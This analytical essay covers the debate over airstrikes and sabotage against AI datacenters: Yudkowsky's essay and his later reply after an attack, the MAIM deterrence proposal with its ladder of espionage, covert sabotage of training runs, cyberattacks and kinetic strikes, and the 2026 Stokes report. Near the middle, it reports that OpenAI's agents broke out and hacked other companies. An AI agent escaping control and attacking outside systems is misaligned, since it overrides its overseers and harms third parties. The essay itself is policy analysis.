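Tan's accusation holds even if the suspect understood everything he read. If a young man believes that everyone will almost certainly die, and that a few named people are causing it, he may conclude that killing one of them is self-defence. Tan argues that newspapers and politicians made this worldview respectable, and that the violence was its "predictable endpoint". He lists the essay's passage on airstrikes among the statements that contributed to it. He also objects to Yudkowsky's reply to a journalist who asked why he wasn't attacking datacenters himself. Yudkowsky said that it wouldn't work, which Tan takes to mean that his restraint is "strategic, not moral".

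John Alioto, an AI engineer who debated Shapira a few days after the attack, made the more careful case. He said nobody is culpable for someone else's crime. But he argued that Yudkowsky's supporters will follow a long, speculative chain of steps from today's AI to the end of the world, yet struggle to see the much shorter one from talk of airstrikes to someone getting hurt. He told Shapira to be like Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons and won people over with ideas, not like the Weather Underground, which planted bombs.

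Alioto's point about the asymmetry is fair, but Sagan is an awkward model for him. Sagan publicised the theory of nuclear winter and warned that a nuclear war might end the human species. His example supports cutting the passage on airstrikes from the essay, but he did not tone down his own forecast.

Abrams (2026), a researcher on extremism, questions the forecasts themselves. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and become readier to support extreme acts. She compares fear of AI with the apocalyptic beliefs of Islamic State and of white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. She does not name Yudkowsky and mostly criticises industry leaders, including Altman. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of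 them attack anyone, so the belief by itself is a poor predictor of violence. Someone who thinks the frightening claim is a fact would also find it hard to follow her advice to rely on "facts and not fear".

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied after the attack with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which mainly argues that violence by individuals cannot stop a worldwide industry. He writes that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, other AI companies would buy the chips. In his view, closing 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He adds that desperation does not make violence effective, just as it would not make killing puppies cure a child's cancer.

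Yudkowsky thinks that only a ban that applies everywhere could work, and that any force used to enforce it would have to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He argues that people can live with even a bad law if they know how to avoid its penalties, but they cannot plan around strangers with private lists of enemies. He says Altman, like everyone else, should have to fear only the law.

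Yudkowsky illustrates avoidable force between states by imagining that North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored datacenter. He thinks the United States and China should tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified, and that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for its rulers, but he would accept that risk rather than let the datacenter keep running.

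This is an easier case than his Russian example of 2023, because North Korea is weak and the United States and China both oppose it. But both countries also opposed its nuclear weapons programme, and backed UN sanctions after its first test in 2006, and neither bombed it. A threat is predictable only if the target believes it, and North Korea has had good reason not to. The people who work in the datacenter may also have no say in whether their government heeds the warning.

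Yudkowsky also accuses some supporters of faster AI development of inventing quotations, including calls for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking" them. He used neither phrase. A lone attacker could attempt to bomb a datacenter, so critics worried about impressionable readers had their own reason to quote him accurately.

### Did the essay influence the suspect?

To show that the essay influenced the suspect, investigators would need evidence such as notes that cite it, a statement that he had read it, or messages in which his views changed afterwards. Tan had good reason to mention such evidence but offers none. The suspect was 16 or 17 when TIME published the essay. Recommending the book would show that he had met Yudkowsky's ideas and liked them, though people often recommend books that confirm what they already think. Abrams notes that before the attack the suspect also told reporters for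 a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, but he could have picked up that view in many places. Altman, for example, wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

The alleged crime also looks nothing like the joint government action against a building that the enforcement clause describes. If Yudkowsky's writing did contribute, it more likely did so through his unusually confident prediction that everyone will die, which would have remained even if the airstrike sentence had been cut.

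Yudkowsky's argument that violence is useless answers Solana's charge of insincerity, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that readers might turn to violence. He grants that stopping some research would buy a little time, and a reader who expects to die soon may value even a little time highly. His argument therefore also depends on his claim that attacks set back the cause, which is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. One commenter under his essay, who had reviewed studies of protest movements, was 80 percent confident that violent protest doesn't work and only 40 percent confident that it backfires. It would be safer to say simply that attacking people is wrong, because that doesn't depend on a forecast. Yudkowsky chose not to rely on this statement, saying that some people would find it unconvincing.

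Yudkowsky accepts that no argument will persuade someone in acute psychosis. He says that leaders can only ask their followers to behave, and that society can't let "the whim of any madman" decide what people may discuss. That seems a sound defense of the warning itself, but a weaker one of careless wording, which is easy to fix, as MIRI's draft showed.

By late 2026 Yudkowsky and MIRI still held to their forecast, despite the attack and the criticism. On the book's first anniversary, 16 September, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post that shares the book's title, celebrated "still being alive and fighting" and recounted how OpenAI's agents had broken out and hacked other companies that summer. (So8res is Soares's username.) In October Soares said there was a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left, and that he had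 stopped saving for retirement, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. But MIRI had become more patient about reaching international agreements. The essay called for them immediately, while MIRI now suggests that the United States and China start with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and work up to binding limits. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which seeks a ban through ordinary US law.

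## Deterrence by sabotage: MAIM and later proposals to strike datacenters

MIRI's draft treaty can start only once the United States and China agree to stop. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which does not depend on such an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

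### Why a rival would sabotage, and how

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, write that a state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Promises would not reassure those rivals. Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

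The most likely route to such a lead is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. A country a few months ahead could then leave all others far behind. It could also lose control of the AI it had built, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies.

Rivals also have the means to interfere. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of responses. It begins with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and then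 physical ("kinetic") strikes on datacenters, which they consider "likely unnecessary". Beyond those, a desperate state might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

They also want states to make this standoff safer. Their forum summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, recommends telling rivals in advance how one would escalate, building datacenters far from cities and letting other states see what goes on inside them. They advise states to guard their AI projects against terrorists but not to try to make them proof against another superpower, because a frightened rival may decide to bomb a project early if nobody can sabotage it quietly.

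Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang considered and rejected a moratorium. They argued that armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But their objection is to a *voluntary* moratorium, and Yudkowsky's essay includes an enforcement clause because he also worried about cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. Both proposals could therefore lead to much the same system of inspections backed by a threat of force. Yudkowsky wants the treaty first, while Hendrycks and his colleagues expect the threats to lead states to negotiate.

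| | The essay | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who threatens whom | A coalition threatens anyone who breaks its ban | Rival powers threaten each other |
| What triggers action | A GPU cluster outside the agreement | A bid for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion |
| Which means come first | Airstrike is the only one named | Espionage, then covert sabotage and cyberattack |
| Is there a treaty? | Yes, and force upholds it | Not at first; sturdier versions add verification |
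| Aim | Stop everyone from building superintelligence | Stop one state from getting it alone, and buy some years |
| Must the reader expect extinction? | Yes, to accept the nuclear risk | No, fear of a rival's dominance is enough |

The last row explains much of MAIM's appeal in Washington, since an official who finds talk of extinction absurd can still believe that China would hate to see America win. But fear of domination also changes the purpose of a strike. In the earlier calculation, a strike could be worth some risk of nuclear war because it might save everyone, including the people of the country under attack. A government that strikes to avoid being dominated is mainly saving itself. It has a stronger motive to strike, but the strike is harder to justify because the rest of the world would share the risk of war and might gain little.

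### Did the essay influence MAIM?

Readers on the forum LessWrong noticed the resemblance. One quoted the essay's sentence on airstrikes and wrote that, at a much more abstract level, it was "not too different" from the escalation ladder. The same reader thought the essay's lack of a ladder was a crucial difference, because including one would have shown officials that Yudkowsky understood how much he was asking for. Another called cyberwar against AI infrastructure "a step up in sophistication" from airstrikes.

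None of them offered evidence that one text came from the other. Hendrycks has worked on AI safety for years and very likely knew the essay, but that doesn't show that he built on it. He and Khoja never mention Yudkowsky in their reply to critics. They compare MAIM instead with nuclear deterrence, with American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

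These comparisons suggest that the two proposals converged. Strategists knew about red lines, escalation ladders and preventive strikes on a rival's weapons programme long before anyone applied them to AI. Yudkowsky drew on the same ideas when he cited the bombing of Osirak. Anyone who has read some nuclear strategy and comes to see superintelligence as a decisive weapon could arrive at strikes on datacenters without reading his essay.

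The most direct testimony suggests that the essay did not make people feel freer to discuss military force. One LessWrong commenter recalled people trying to convince him that Yudkowsky's mention of strikes had harmed AI policy more than almost anything else anyone had done, and citing the mockery on Twitter as proof. He thought many people in the field privately accepted that military force could have a role but kept quiet for fear of a gaffe. A commenter who worked in Washington policy was baffled by this, writing that the gaffe there would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out military force. A third said that he and others had worried in 2023 that the essay would discredit AI safety as a whole, but that so many people now had concerns about AI safety that it no longer mattered much.

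If these recollections are typical, the essay made strikes harder to discuss among AI safety advocates for a time, and it was people clearly outside that group who revived the subject. In December 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a debate whose positions included military preemption to ensure that nobody builds human-level AI (CNAS 2025). Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, complains in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* of "whispers in war colleges" and "shouts from Silicon Valley" about bombing datacenters, which he calls irresponsible rhetoric that is "taking hold in capitals around the world". But AI also became far more capable over these years, and that alone would have brought strategists to the subject.

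### Would it work?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the fullest assessment in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney separates two claims that *Superintelligence Strategy* conflates: that states will restrain each other through sabotage, and that they should. One LessWrong reader had the same complaint, that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang kept presenting what they wanted as inevitable.

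Delaney breaks the factual claim into three steps, assuming the United States is in the lead. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, leading to a confrontation.

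**Detection.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold added that a sudden leap in capability could surprise rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has these problems, and that MAIM would ease them through inspections and openness. They are right that states would misread each other without MAIM, but a mistaken report does more harm when sabotage is the accepted response.

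Delaney thinks Chinese spies could probably follow what American labs are doing. Predicting where that work will lead is harder, and many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will ever reach superintelligence. This is less of a problem for the essay's enforcement clause, because satellites and sales records can reveal a large GPU cluster but not an intelligence recursion. The clause loses that advantage as training needs fewer chips.

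**Red lines.** Several critics argue that MAIM has no clear threshold. Delaney says a leading state could add computing capacity in small increments, none alarming enough to justify an attack. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so rivals who saw a state cross the line would be too late to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They add that vague threats can also deter. For example, nobody has tested how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be before Washington retaliated. They concede, however, that "AGI" is too vague to be a useful threshold.

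The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone notices a blackout. There is no such event when an AI lab hands over more of its research to machines each month, and "fully autonomous" describes only the end of that process. Yudkowsky's 2023 argument for announcing threats early also favours clear lines. His essay's line was in principle clearer than MAIM's, though it never said how large a training run had to be to cross it. MIRI's draft specifies the size, but it also makes the use of force depend on evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, which brings back some of the vagueness.

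**Hidden and dispersed computing.** Delaney notes that the United States might continue AI development in hardened underground sites or split its training runs among many places. LessWrong commenters doubted that cyberattacks could disable dozens of separate campuses for more than days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that moving underground would use up time and money that a country needs for the race, and that a country that did so anyway would reveal its intentions.

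This objection is a bigger problem for the essay than for MAIM. To prevent one state from dominating, its rivals only have to keep it from getting far ahead, and the leader will want the largest clusters it can build, however efficient small ones become. Yudkowsky wants to stop everyone from reaching a fixed level of danger. Once a few hundred chips are enough to reach it, his plan fails if even one hidden server room is missed. MAIM has the same problem to the extent that it is meant to prevent a loss of control over AI as well as dominance by one state.

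**Whether the threat would deter.** The RAND group pointed out that a state which gives up its project loses the project, and a state whose project is sabotaged also loses the project. So why give up? The point is easier to see in symbols. Let V be what a state hopes to gain from finishing, m the chance that sabotage stops it, D any further harm it suffers if that happens, and H the cost of protecting the project. If stopping counts as zero, the threat works only when

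m × D + H > (1 − m) × V

If the saboteurs only end the project, D is zero, and the state should race even if it expects to fail nine times out of ten, unless protecting the project is expensive. Suppose V is 100, the chance of sabotage is 0.8 and the state spends nothing on protection. To deter the state, D has to exceed 25, so the additional harm must be worth more than a quarter of the prize, which is supposed to be mastery of the world.

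Abecassis made a similar objection. Hendrycks and Khoja accept for the sake of argument that a determined state might race regardless. They reply that sabotage would still slow it down, force it to spend heavily on protection and expose its intentions, and that others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". These effects would raise H and D in the formula. But most of D would have to come from the next steps, which Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify. The quiet lower rungs of the ladder therefore depend on fear of the upper ones. The essay's airstrike has the same weakness, since a country that loses only a datacenter can build another.

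**Escalation.** Delaney expects China to fear fierce retaliation for any attack on American soil. Datacenters also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might take a strike on them for a broader attack than Beijing intended. His list of possible Chinese actions ranges from cyberattacks to the assassination of leading researchers, missile strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the United States. The RAND group called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

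Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the aggression and sabotage is self-defence. They also warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing from the leaders, so ruling out sabotage would not make anyone safe. An escalation ladder, they add, gives both sides time to negotiate before anyone launches missiles.

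The ladder is an improvement on the essay, which went straight from a treaty to an airstrike, but it helps only if the other side treats a cyberattack as a warning and not as the start of a war. The example of Iran is not encouraging. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja cited American action against Iran's nuclear programme as an analogy for MAIM, and within six months the two countries were at war. The essay's threat is more legitimate than MAIM's, because the countries making it would have stopped their own large training runs first. Under MAIM, a state may sabotage others while continuing its own work, although Delaney thinks China would probably have to offer restraint in return to get the United States to back down.

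According to Delaney, whether such a standoff is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be. By this reasoning, someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause should accept some kinetic strikes and some risk of escalation. This is roughly Yudkowsky's position, but it doesn't require his certainty about extinction.

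### Amazon's datacenters and the Stokes report

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes showed that a state may be willing to attack datacenters, but they provide little evidence about MAIM. Iran was not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence, and Amazon's sites there sell general computing services. The war had also already begun, Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the datacenters were in third countries.

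The possible consequences of a strike depend most on where the datacenter is. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese datacenters will be on home soil, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". A frontier project in the Gulf would lack that protection, because a rival could hit it without bombing the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the choice of site as a strategic decision and examines which kinds of AI work companies can safely place in which countries.

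The proposal closest to the headlines of 2023 is *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, published with CNAS on 27 August 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. The report's summary is measured and does not mention strikes. It recommends talks with China and an exercise in which officials would work through when and how the United States would intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes also writes that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant and that Chinese developers are not pursuing it as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley is, which undercuts MAIM's premise.

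Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the body of the report, where Stokes writes that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems, that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." According to press accounts, Stokes wanted the government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from getting there first, including strikes before it had succeeded. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes his warning that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

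So the press did not invent the strikes, though one suspicious reader concluded that it had after failing to find them in the report. But some headlines presented planning for strikes as a recommendation to carry them out. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) told German readers of a "crazy proposal" that the United States *should* bomb China's AGI datacenters. Solana had shortened Yudkowsky's clause in much the same way.

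William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking datacenters over what China might do with them would be the height of recklessness and could start a war between nuclear powers. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), whose AI-generated summary calls the recommendation "widely criticized as reckless". 华侨网's Chinese-language report *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) names only one critic, Hartung. It acknowledges that a think tank does not make American policy but accuses Stokes of poisoning the atmosphere.

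These critics attacked the likely consequences of the idea, whereas in 2023 much of the anger had been about Yudkowsky himself, whether he was inciting violence and whether he meant what he said. Stokes's profession helped him, since people expect a former security official to discuss bombing. He was also speaking after Iran had struck datacenters. Futurism's article noted that he was not the first to suggest bombing them and quoted Yudkowsky's 2023 sentence about airstrikes.

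Comparing Stokes's proposal to Yudkowsky's makes it look fairer than it is, because the two have only airstrikes in common. Yudkowsky's ban would have bound the United States as well as China, with every country giving up the same thing. Stokes considered strikes that would keep China from reaching AGI first, and he also advised Washington to prepare to steal the technology if China succeeded.
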